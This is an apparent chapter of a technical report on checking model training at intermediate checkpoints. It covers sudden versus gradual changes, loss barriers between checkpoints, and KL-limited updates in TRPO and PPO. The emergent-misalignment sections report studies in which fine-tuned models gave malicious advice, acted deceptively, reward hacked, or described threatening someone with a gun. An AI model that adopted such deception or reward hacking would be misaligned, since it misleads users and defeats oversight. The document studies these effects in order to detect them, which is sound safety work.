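When two neighbouring checkpoints behave very differently, there are three possibilities. A single update may have caused most of the difference. The change may have been fast but spread over tens or hundreds of updates, as with the two weights. Or it may have been slow, and looks sudden only because the checkpoints are thousands of steps apart. (The choice of metric can also make gradual change look like a jump.)

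Inductive verification assumes that each version of the model resembles the one before. A jump in one update breaks this assumption. A fast transition is consistent with it but can use up the inspector's margin before the next check. A slow change mainly requires a check partway through.

### When emergent misalignment appears

The most closely studied transition of this kind in language models is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. In unrelated conversations, the models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

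In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied when this happens during training. They used LoRA to fine-tune 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Each run took about 40 steps. They report saving a checkpoint every 5 steps, although their results list steps such as 8, 12 and 28.

At each checkpoint, the model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence was about what the model would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, but the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment. They called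 a checkpoint safe if the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

Each of the 12 models had two training runs with different random seeds. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and three more in one run. For each run that ended in misalignment, the table shows how much of the coding task the model had learned by the last safe checkpoint.

| Run | Last safe step | Share of the task learned |
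| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, 93% of the task learning came before misalignment. The exceptions are the second Qwen3-235B run and the Llama run, where stopping before misalignment would have meant losing a quarter and an eighth of that learning, respectively. Misalignment emerged late only relative to task learning, although Schreiber and Goldstein describe it as emerging late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had mastered insecure code by step 8 and became misaligned soon afterwards, with most of the run remaining.

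A developer who sees the task score level off may conclude that little is still changing, just before the model's wider behaviour gets worse. One possible reason for this order is that training does not settle on the narrow solution, in which the model misbehaves only on the training task. *Follow the Gradient* cites 2026 research for the claim that a generally misaligned model reaches a lower loss and is more stable than a narrowly misaligned one.

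A "safe" label also does not rule out a real difference that is too small to reach statistical significance with 720 completions. In a further test, Schreiber and Goldstein gave the models instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as telling them to be evil. Under three such instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Much of the change in Qwen3-235B had therefore already happened at a checkpoint that passed the ordinary test. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved more like its secure-code counterpart.

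The order was different for other kinds of harm and other training data. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell significantly in 13 runs. In 11 of these, the models had learned 99% of the task on average before the scores fell. In the other two, the scores fell when the model had learned 6% of the task or none of it. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint after step 4. By then, the training loss had gone through about 39% of its total decrease on average. This is less surprising than the result for code, because giving dangerous medical advice is close to what the alignment test measures.

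The researchers could not tell when GPT-4o changed during fine-tuning because OpenAI's service returns only the finished model. They tried to make checkpoints by fine-tuning on successive portions of the data, but small portions produced no measurable change and large ones produced models that had already changed. They then trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

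Like insecure code, reward hacking can trigger misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which models became misaligned after learning to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how developers score a task, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that misalignment rose during reinforcement learning at about the time a model learned to cheat on its coding tasks. This suggests that the start of cheating is a good time for an extra inspection. But the fact that cheating and misalignment rose together over a training run doesn't show that either change happened in a single update.

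### The dispute over sharp transitions

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) makes the strongest claim of suddenness. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with the simplest possible LoRA update, with rank one, and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Because the update had so few trained weights, they could also follow its direction during training.

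Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this kind of experiment with Qwen2.5-14B. They trained it first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, saving the weights every 5 steps. To look for a sharp turn, they computed the cosine between the direction from the current weights to those 5 steps earlier and the direction from the current weights to those 5 steps later. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight and 1 if training doubles back.

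The measure spiked near step 200 when the model first trained on risky advice, but it did not spike in the two later phases. Rao and colleagues conclude that such turns don't consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour. They tested behaviour less often than they saved the weights, so they can't tell whether the behaviour changed in a single update.

The researchers also found a fast transition that was partly an artefact of the data. A misaligned model seemed to recover within 5 steps, after 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. A sudden improvement on an alignment test may therefore reflect a change in style that a model can learn quickly.

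Rao and colleagues also doubt the scoring. Like Turner and colleagues, they count an answer as misaligned when a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers could therefore rise steeply even if typical alignment scores fell gradually from 35 to 25. This objection is more about how fast the change happens than whether it happens. Schreiber and Goldstein identified the same seven misaligned runs whether they used average scores or the share of low scores.

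Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give the best evidence for gradual change. They fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models on several narrow datasets and compared misalignment with the training loss rather than the number of steps. In most cases, misalignment rose smoothly, roughly logarithmically, as the loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, but found no strong case where one led to clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower loss.

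Misalignment can vary smoothly with the loss and still rise steeply within 20 steps, if the loss drops steeply over those same steps. The smooth relationship is also consistent with the finding that models learn the task before they become misaligned. A model that already writes insecure code nearly every time can keep lowering its loss by assigning that code higher probability, and misalignment may grow during this stage. The low learning rate that helped GPT-4o may have worked simply because the run ended before the loss had fallen as far.

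Together, these experiments suggest that the change can happen within a few dozen fine-tuning steps. They don't show that it happens in a single update, and nobody in this dispute has published tests of behaviour after every step.

### A jump measured after every update

In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) measured every update, though in small models and on a much simpler behaviour. They fine-tuned models on ten sentences whose correct last word has a close synonym. For example, "The orphan watched other families through the window with quiet" should end in "longing", not "yearning".

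Steady movement in the logits can look like a jump in the probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the correct word's logit starts 6 below its rival's and gains 0.5 on it per step. The correct word's probability starts at 0.2% and reaches 12% after 8 steps, 88% after 16 and 99.8% after 24. Checkpoints saved every 12 steps would show only 0.2%, 50% and 99.8%, but measuring at every step would show a steep climb in which no step adds more than about 12 percentage points.

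In SmolLM-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, the probability of "longing" by contrast changed little for several steps, then rose from about 50% to 95% in step 9 alone. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni call such transitions phantoms. They attribute this jump to the conversion from logits to probabilities, because their measure of the gap between the two words' logits rose by only 0.009 in that step.

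The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation for the model's real logits. Changing a logit by 0.009 can move a probability by at most about 0.2 percentage points. To go from 50% to 95%, the word's logit must rise by about 2.9 relative to all other words combined. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni compute their gap from word vectors scaled to length 1, so it differs from the gap the model uses. If the reported probabilities are right, the real logits jumped too, and this is a true case of a large change in one update.

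Whether a change was abrupt depended on the training settings. Another sentence, ending in "purpose", improved gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 but jumped at 0.00003. In SmolLM-360M, nine of the ten sentences jumped with full fine-tuning and none did with LoRA at the same learning rate. However, LoRA also changed the model more slowly, and two sentences had not switched to the correct word after 50 steps. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, all ten sentences still jumped with LoRA, which the researchers can't explain. Ten hand-picked sentences are little evidence of how common such jumps are, but a developer can't assume that fine-tuning will be smooth because it was smooth at a slightly lower learning rate.

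### Changes that sparse checkpoints hide or blur

Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss a large change altogether. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects for 391 updates and tested them after each of the first ten. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the error rates of all three rose sharply, reaching early peaks after 3, 5 and 6 updates. Two of the models then recovered quickly and went on to learn the dialects, but the third never fully recovered.

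The evaluation loss only weakly reflected these collapses. For the two models that recovered, comparing the original with the final checkpoint would have shown better dialect recognition, somewhat worse Mandarin recognition, and no sign of a collapse. The researchers used the full learning rate from the first step. Developers usually raise it gradually, which may make such collapses milder.

To test whether the collapse caused the lasting damage to Mandarin, Wang and colleagues altered the early updates so that the models avoided the collapse. Errors in Mandarin still rose later in training, towards the level of the original runs. The slow decline therefore did not depend on the fast collapse, so an inspector who prevents or repairs a sudden failure still has to look for gradual ones.

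Sparse checkpoints make it hard to tell when a change happened. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a language model on 100 million words and tested its preference for grammatical sentences in 67 categories. They saved checkpoints at irregular steps, such as 100, 350 and 1,250, less often as training went on, up to step 30,800. They used two statistical methods to estimate when the model began to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For the nine categories the model learned late, the average estimate was step 20,367 with one method and step 6,994 with the other.

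Both methods used the same checkpoints, so their disagreement comes more from the methods than from the model. One method compares the plain averages before and after each possible date, so a few unusual checkpoints near either end can dominate the result. Both methods also return a date even if the change was gradual, so neither can show that a transition was fast.

The table lists the most that each set of measurements can establish about speed.

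| Study | Spacing of the checks | Speed of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prakash and Dontabhaktuni | Every update | Mostly within one update for some sentences, gradual for others |
| Wang and colleagues | Every update for the first ten | Collapse within 3 to 6 updates |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | About every 4 or 5 updates | Within a 40-step run; a one-update jump is possible but not shown |
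| Rao and colleagues | Every 5 updates for weights, less often for behaviour | A turn in the weights near step 200; behaviour not dated to one update |
| Zhang and colleagues | By training loss | Smooth as the loss falls; speed in steps not shown |
| Manna and colleagues | Irregular, sparser later | Unknown |

Developers who find a large difference between two checkpoints can often determine its cause by replaying that part of the run. They restart from the earlier checkpoint with the same data in the same order, save the model after every update, and test whether one update accounts for most of the difference. They need the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights, and hardware that gives identical results each time. Without these, the replayed transition may come earlier or later than the original. In the two-weight example, starting only 10% further from the saddle makes the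 whole transition happen about ten steps earlier.

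## What a low-loss path between checkpoints shows

An inspector with two checkpoints can also mix their weights to build the networks between them, then measure the loss of each. Two trained networks are mode-connected if a path of low loss joins them, and linearly mode-connected if the straight line between them has low loss. ("Mode" is another name for a minimum of the loss.) A low-loss path is not a reliable guide to whether two checkpoints behave alike, since connected networks can behave very differently, and networks that compute the same function can have a barrier of high loss between them.

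### Measuring a loss barrier

Let w₁ and w₂ be the two sets of weights. For α between 0 and 1, the network on the straight line between them has the weights

w(α) = (1 − α)w₁ + αw₂.

The loss barrier is the largest value along the line of

L(w(α)) − [(1 − α)L(w₁) + αL(w₂)].

The expression in brackets interpolates the losses at the two ends, so a steady rise from a low loss to a higher one doesn't count as a barrier. Some researchers instead subtract the average of the two end losses from the highest loss on the line. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which mixes the weights of two language models, counts only a rise above the higher end. Suppose the ends have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and the loss bulges to 0.5 at the midpoint. The barrier is 0.1 by the formula above, 0.2 if the average is subtracted, and zero if only a rise above the higher end counts. The choice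 matters when comparing an early checkpoint with a late one, but hardly matters for two finished networks with equal losses.

The result also depends on the data and on how many points along the path are tested, because a narrow peak between two points would go unnoticed. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) tested 121 points in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. Their networks used batch normalization, which relies on averages collected during training. An interpolated network has no such averages because it was never trained, so they computed them with an extra pass over the data for each interpolated network. Layer normalization, which transformers commonly use, doesn't need this correction because it uses only the current input.

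### Curved paths between independent networks

Garipov and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting points. They then looked for a curve of the form

w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂,

where θ is a third set of weights that bends the path. They repeatedly picked a random t between 0 and 1, measured the loss of the network at that point, and adjusted θ to lower it. The table shows the highest test error on CIFAR-10.

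| Network | At the ends | On the straight line | On the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |

With ten classes, an error of 90% is no better than guessing. The curve avoided almost all of this.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found the same thing with a method from chemistry. It places a chain of networks between the two ends and moves each one at right angles to the chain to lower its loss. Along the resulting paths, the test error of deep networks rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures in 100 classes. The training loss of one network, ResNet-56, rose from 0.002 to 0.014 on CIFAR-10, still far below the 2.3 of an untrained network.

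These curves come from a search for low loss, and training doesn't follow them. If such a curve joins almost any two good networks, finding one doesn't help distinguish a checkpoint that kept a property from one that lost it. A straight line is a stricter test because it can't curve around a region of high loss.

### When two runs stay connected

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied how early in training a network can be copied so that error barely rises along the straight line between the two finished copies. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. They measured the error at 30 points along the line and counted the copies as connected if it rose by less than 2 percentage points.

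When the copies shared no training (k = 0), the error along the path between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small classifier of handwritten digits. The other networks needed some shared training for the error to stay low.

| Network | Data | Shared training needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
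| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became connected later, and Inception-v3 didn't become connected at any point tested.

The networks were far from fully trained when this happened. ResNet-20 still had a test error of about 25%, compared with 8.3% at the end. Its two copies ended up separated by more than half the distance that the network travels over all of training. Loss can therefore stay flat along a line that spans a large distance in weight space.

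A different data order changes every later update, whereas Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested a single small change in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a ResNet-20, slightly altered the copy's weights, and trained both networks on the same data in the same order, using exactly repeatable computations. Without the alteration, the two networks finished identical. Altering one weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks, even though the change was well below normal hardware noise.

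This sensitivity faded quickly. The same small alterations produced much smaller barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large alterations, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. A wider and shallower network with a longer warm-up was less sensitive at the start, but a barrier still appeared.

If a replica doesn't match the original exactly, an inspector who studies the first steps of its training is checking a different network, even if both used the same data and settings.

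Fine-tuning is usually more stable. Kwok and colleagues took a ResNet-50 checkpoint from late in training on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to classify CIFAR-10 images. Alterations of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier. Language models were less predictable. For BERT, an early language model from Google, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of five tasks. Longer pre-training could also make OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. In these language models, the distance between the final weights was of little or no use for estimating the barrier.

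### Equal functions with a barrier between them

The network f(x) = abx outputs x both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. At the midpoint between these settings, a = b = 0 and the output is always zero. The loss ½(ab − 1)² is 0 at both ends and 0.5 at the midpoint, so the straight path between the two settings crosses a loss barrier even though both compute the same function.

No curved path avoids this barrier, because a has to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1, and the output is zero when it does. A second hidden unit opens a way around. Take f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x and start with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0:

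1. Raise a₂ to 1. This has no effect while b₂ is 0.
2. Lower b₁ to 0 and raise b₂ to 1 at the same rate, so that the sum in brackets stays at 1.
3. Move a₁ from 1 to −1, which has no effect while b₁ is 0.
4. Lower b₁ to −1 and b₂ to 0 at the same rate. The first product rises as the second falls.
5. Lower a₂ to 0.

The output is x throughout. Draxler and colleagues similarly use a spare unit to explain why large networks have low-loss paths between their minima. In their explanation, one part of the network can take over another part's function while that other part changes.

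Larger networks also have a permutation symmetry. The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, so exchanging two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer with only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. For example, the network

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(b₁x) + a₂·ReLU(b₂x)

outputs x if the first unit has a₁ = b₁ = 1 and handles positive inputs, while the second has a₂ = b₂ = −1 and handles negative ones. If the units trade places, the function is the same, but every weight at the midpoint between the two versions is zero.

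To remove barriers of this kind, researchers reorder one network's units to match the other's before interpolating. With this method, *Git Re-Basin* (2022) joined independently trained large ResNets by straight lines without a barrier, but it did not succeed with thin networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of this evidence concerns pairs. An order that connects a network to a second one may not connect it to a third. Transformers have further symmetries besides permutations, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains, so reordering the units may leave a barrier between transformers that compute the same function. (Rescaling neighbouring layers can also create one.)

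Permutations are a less likely explanation for a barrier between two versions of the same network, since both begin with their units in the same order. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of their diverged ResNets and found that the barriers did not shrink. They infer that the networks had learned different functions, although a better matching method might have found an order that reduced the barriers.

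### Flat paths between different functions

Constant loss along the line between two checkpoints does not show how they behave on inputs that are missing from the data. Suppose a network computes f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct output is x₁, and x₂ is zero in every training example, so w₂ has no effect on the loss. Checkpoints with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) both have a loss of zero, and so does every point between them. But on the input (0, 1), the first checkpoint outputs 0 and the second outputs 5.

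Plain gradient descent would never move w₂ here because its gradient is always zero, but weight decay would shrink it. With a learning rate and decay strength of 0.01 each, w₂ shrinks by 0.01% per step and falls from 5 to about 1.8 in 10,000 steps, with almost no effect on the training loss.

In a two-layer network, the gradient itself can have the same effect, as it did in the skewed six-weight network. The training loss falls smoothly along the straight line between that network's weights before and after the step, so the barrier is zero.

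Real networks joined by a low-loss path can also give different answers. Garipov and colleagues found that two independently trained copies of ResNet-164 classified 20% of CIFAR-100 test images differently, although a curve of nearly constant error can join such a pair. They also saved several versions of a similar network during one run, a few passes through the data apart, raising and lowering the learning rate in between. Loss and test error were lower on the straight lines between successive versions than at the ends, but two versions from the same run still disagreed on 14.6% of the test images.

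Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that two copies of a network classified differently. In ordinary networks, this count had no visible relationship to the barrier between the copies. The two were related in heavily pruned networks, meaning those with most of their weights removed. For a pruned ResNet-20, disagreements fell from about 1,100 images to 350 once the copies became connected. Part of this drop came from better accuracy, since two networks that both classify an image correctly must agree on it.

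### Barriers that reflect how a model generalizes

Sometimes a barrier reveals a difference that ordinary tests miss. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues examined 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the final layer. The researchers measured the loss on ordinary examples along the straight lines between the models. Grouping models with low barriers between them produced two clusters, the smaller containing 12 models.

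| Cluster | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy on word-overlap traps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The misleading test pairs, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog", share all their words but differ in meaning. Both clusters of models did badly on these pairs, but the smaller cluster relied much more on shared words. The sharpness of each model's minimum poorly predicted this difference.

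The clusters came from ordinary data, without the traps. An inspector could therefore use barriers as a warning that two models may differ on inputs nobody has thought to test. On another task, recognizing questions with the same meaning, models near the centre of a cluster moved deeper into it as training continued, so the warning might come early. But interpolating between all pairs of 100 models took 114 hours of GPU time, even though BERT is tiny by current standards.

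A curved path was less informative than a straight one. Juneja and colleagues found a curved path between a model from each group along which loss on ordinary examples stayed nearly constant, but loss on the traps peaked along the way. Behaviour also changed along straight lines between models in the weaker group, where loss on the traps was much lower partway along than at either end. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer, had barriers of similar size but showed no clear clusters, so a barrier that indicates a different strategy in one model family may not do so in another.

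In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained two networks to classify pictures using different features. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 picture, in a position that indicated the correct class. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures learned to use the box, while another trained on the original pictures had to use the objects. When the researchers moved the boxes at random, the first network's accuracy fell sharply and the second's stayed the same.

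The researchers found curves of low loss between the two networks but no straight path of low loss, even after reordering the hidden units. Performance on the altered pictures changed along the curves. Lubana and colleagues argue that if a loss barrier remains between two networks after accounting for symmetries, the networks must rely on different features of the input. Networks with no barrier between them can still rely on different features, as the example with the unused input x₂ shows. Lubana and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of connectivity, in which the loss must also stay low on altered versions of the data. This stricter test helps only if the inspector knows which alterations to try.

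Lubana and colleagues also showed that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data can leave a network relying on a misleading cue. A fine-tuned network often remains linearly connected to the original. When a developer fine-tunes a model to remove a fault, a low-loss path back to the old checkpoint is therefore not a good sign, because the fault may have survived along with everything else.

### Low-loss basins in large language models

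*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) observes that the loss usually stays low along a straight path between two networks in weight space only if they shared early training or their symmetries have been aligned. Language models fine-tuned from the same base model share most of their training, so they are good candidates for such a path. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) makes this argument for merging these models, but notes that it doesn't guarantee that every pair of fine-tuned checkpoints can be merged successfully.

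*Diffract* (2026) tested how this depends on the amount of shared training. It trained copies of 1-billion, 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter language models further on mathematics, code, general text or instructions, then interpolated between the copies. When the shared pre-training covered only 20 billion tokens, the interpolated models scored below the straight line between the two endpoints' scores. After 400 billion tokens they were roughly on that line, and after 4 trillion they were above it, most clearly in the 7-billion-parameter model. Staying in the basin therefore seems to get easier as models get larger and train for longer. In the BERT and OLMo results, by contrast, longer pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, but those experiments altered the weights during fine-tuning on a single task.

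*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends the alignment of symmetries to large models that were trained independently. It interpolates linearly between these models and evaluates the resulting language models by their loss and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Like the scores in *Diffract*, these measures show whether the interpolated models are still competent, but not whether they still refuse dangerous requests or whether they deceive their users.

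Research on random changes to the weights addresses safety more directly. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes basins in terms of benchmark scores and credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues. That paper argued that safety has its own basin, with the model safe inside it and unsafe outside.

Such a basin would be useful for inductive verification if the inspector knew its width in the direction of training. Random noise doesn't measure that width, because a trained change can alter a model's behaviour at a far smaller size than random noise can, as it did with Nemotron. A model could therefore be in the middle of a basin that is wide when measured with noise, and still be a short training run from its edge.

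## Limiting output change and choosing when to check

A small change in the weights can leave a model's behaviour unchanged or transform it, depending on the direction of the change. A developer who wants each update to have a small effect can therefore limit the change in the outputs directly, and several common training methods do this approximately. These limits usually apply to the average change over a sample of inputs, and to one update at a time, so an inspector still has to decide how many updates to allow between full checks.

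### A step with a fixed effect on the outputs

Ordinary gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss most for a given length of step. The natural gradient instead lowers the loss most for a given KL divergence between the old and new outputs. Write g for the gradient and Δ for the update. For a small update the average KL is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, so the problem is to

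minimize g · Δ subject to ½ΔᵀFΔ = δ,

where δ is the KL that the developer allows. At the solution, g + λFΔ = 0 for some number λ, because otherwise a slightly different Δ would lower the loss further at the same KL. This gives Δ = −F⁻¹g/λ, and the KL limit determines λ:

Δ = −√(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g.

Suppose a model has two weights, a diagonal F with entries 100 and 1, a gradient of (1, 1), and a KL limit of 0.005. The natural-gradient step is about (−0.001, −0.1), so it mostly moves the second weight, which hardly affects the outputs. A plain gradient step of the same length would produce a KL of about 0.25, fifty times the limit.

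*Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks* (Pascanu and Bengio, 2013) points out that a small step of this kind has the same effect on the outputs however the network is parametrized, so rescaling neighbouring layers does not change that effect. The approximation holds only near the current weights. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives its error as cubic in the step size, so doubling the step makes the error about eight times as large.

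The KL is an average over inputs, and developers can compute it without knowing the correct answers. Pascanu and Bengio note that developers can choose these inputs to make the limit stricter where they want the model to "look more carefully". For example, developers could include many harmful requests. But for a model with 175 billion weights, F has about 3 × 10²² entries, so developers have to approximate it or compute only its products with vectors.

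Benjamin and colleagues avoided F by penalizing changes in the network's outputs. They trained a network on eight digit-recognition tasks in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They stored 1,024 examples from earlier tasks, along with the network's outputs on them, and penalized changes from those outputs. This preserved performance on the first task better than retraining on the stored examples did. The method also did better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that matter for old tasks, but worse than synaptic intelligence, another weight-based method.

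### The guarantee behind TRPO

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proved what a KL limit can guarantee in reinforcement learning, where a model makes a series of choices in different situations. For a language model, each choice is the next token, and the situation is the prompt plus the text so far.

To judge an update in advance, developers can estimate the new version's reward by assuming that it meets the same situations as the old one. Call this estimate L. It can be wrong because new choices lead to new situations. The theorem limits the error:

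J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max KL(old‖new), with C = 4Aγ/(1 − γ)².

J is the expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step of delay. A is the largest amount by which any choice can be better or worse than the old version's average in the same situation. The maximum is over all possible situations. The right-hand side equals J for the old version, so any update that raises the right-hand side must also raise J.

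The proof uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If α is the largest total variation between the two versions in any situation, their choices can be paired so that they disagree with probability at most α each time. The estimate L correctly accounts for the first disagreement. An error in L requires at least two disagreements, so it is of order α², and α² is at most the KL.

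This guarantee concerns the reward and nothing else. If a new behaviour is harmful but doesn't lower the reward, the theorem allows it.

The theoretical penalty is also too strict to use. With A = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600, so an update with a maximum KL of 0.0001 is certain to help only if the estimated improvement exceeds 3.96. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed KL limit of 0.01, and averaged the KL over sampled situations instead of taking the maximum over all situations. They could test the maximum only on a simple pole-balancing problem, where training with it was somewhat slower but otherwise similar. The practical algorithm learned to make simulated robots hop and walk, but the natural gradient with a fixed penalty did not.

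### Sampled inputs and all inputs

Replacing the maximum KL with an average is still common. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, averages the KL over each training batch because the maximum is intractable to compute.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) show that limiting the average change in outputs also limits how much expected reward one update can lose in the worst case. Similarly, if the average total variation over a set of prompts is at most 0.01, the average rate of harmful replies to those prompts can change by at most one percentage point.

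However, an average KL, like a benchmark average, can be small despite a large change on rare inputs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* with two versions of a model that differ in only one situation. That situation occurs with probability p and has a KL of 1, so the average KL is p. TRPO's limit of 0.01 would therefore allow a KL of 1 on one prompt in a hundred. That is enough for a model that always refused a request to refuse it only 37% of the time.

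### What PPO keeps and gives up

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO), replaced TRPO's constraint with a simpler rule. Let r be the new probability of a sampled choice divided by its old probability, and let Â estimate how much better than average the choice was. PPO maximizes the average of

min(r · Â, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · Â),

where clip moves any value of r outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearest end of it. Once a good choice has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely brings no further gain.

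PPO's clipping keeps TRPO's aim of staying close to the old version of the model and needs only ordinary gradients, but it does not enforce a limit on the change. All token choices depend on the same weights, so training on one token can push another token's ratio far above the range. If that other token was a good choice, its own term then has no gradient to bring the ratio back down.

Clipping nevertheless worked well on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training without any limit scored −0.39, clipping scored 0.82, and the best adaptive KL penalty scored 0.74. The adaptive penalty is doubled or halved to keep the KL near a target, but the KL still occasionally missed the target by a wide margin.

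The ratio is also a poor measure of change for language models. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, so PPO allows the change, even though 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other tokens. If a rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, but only about one percentage point has moved. They instead limit an estimate of the total variation at each token. This made training more stable in their experiments, but it also checks only sampled text.

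Developers often add a different penalty, based on the KL divergence from the model at the start of reinforcement learning. This discourages drift over the whole run, whereas TRPO and PPO compare each version only with a recent one. But the penalty can be weak. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, and a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the model that maximizes reward minus the penalty has e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the starting model's odds of answering correctly.

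### Output change and forgetting

Recent experiments support measuring outputs instead of weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured how much its scores on unrelated benchmarks fell. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

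The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. In a small image classifier, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. Some networks forgot a lot after small weight changes, and others had large weight changes without forgetting. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

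This helps an inspector, who can measure the KL on the new task without a list of everything the model could do before. But the relationship concerns average benchmark scores after whole fine-tuning runs. It may not hold for rare behaviours, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test it in frontier models.

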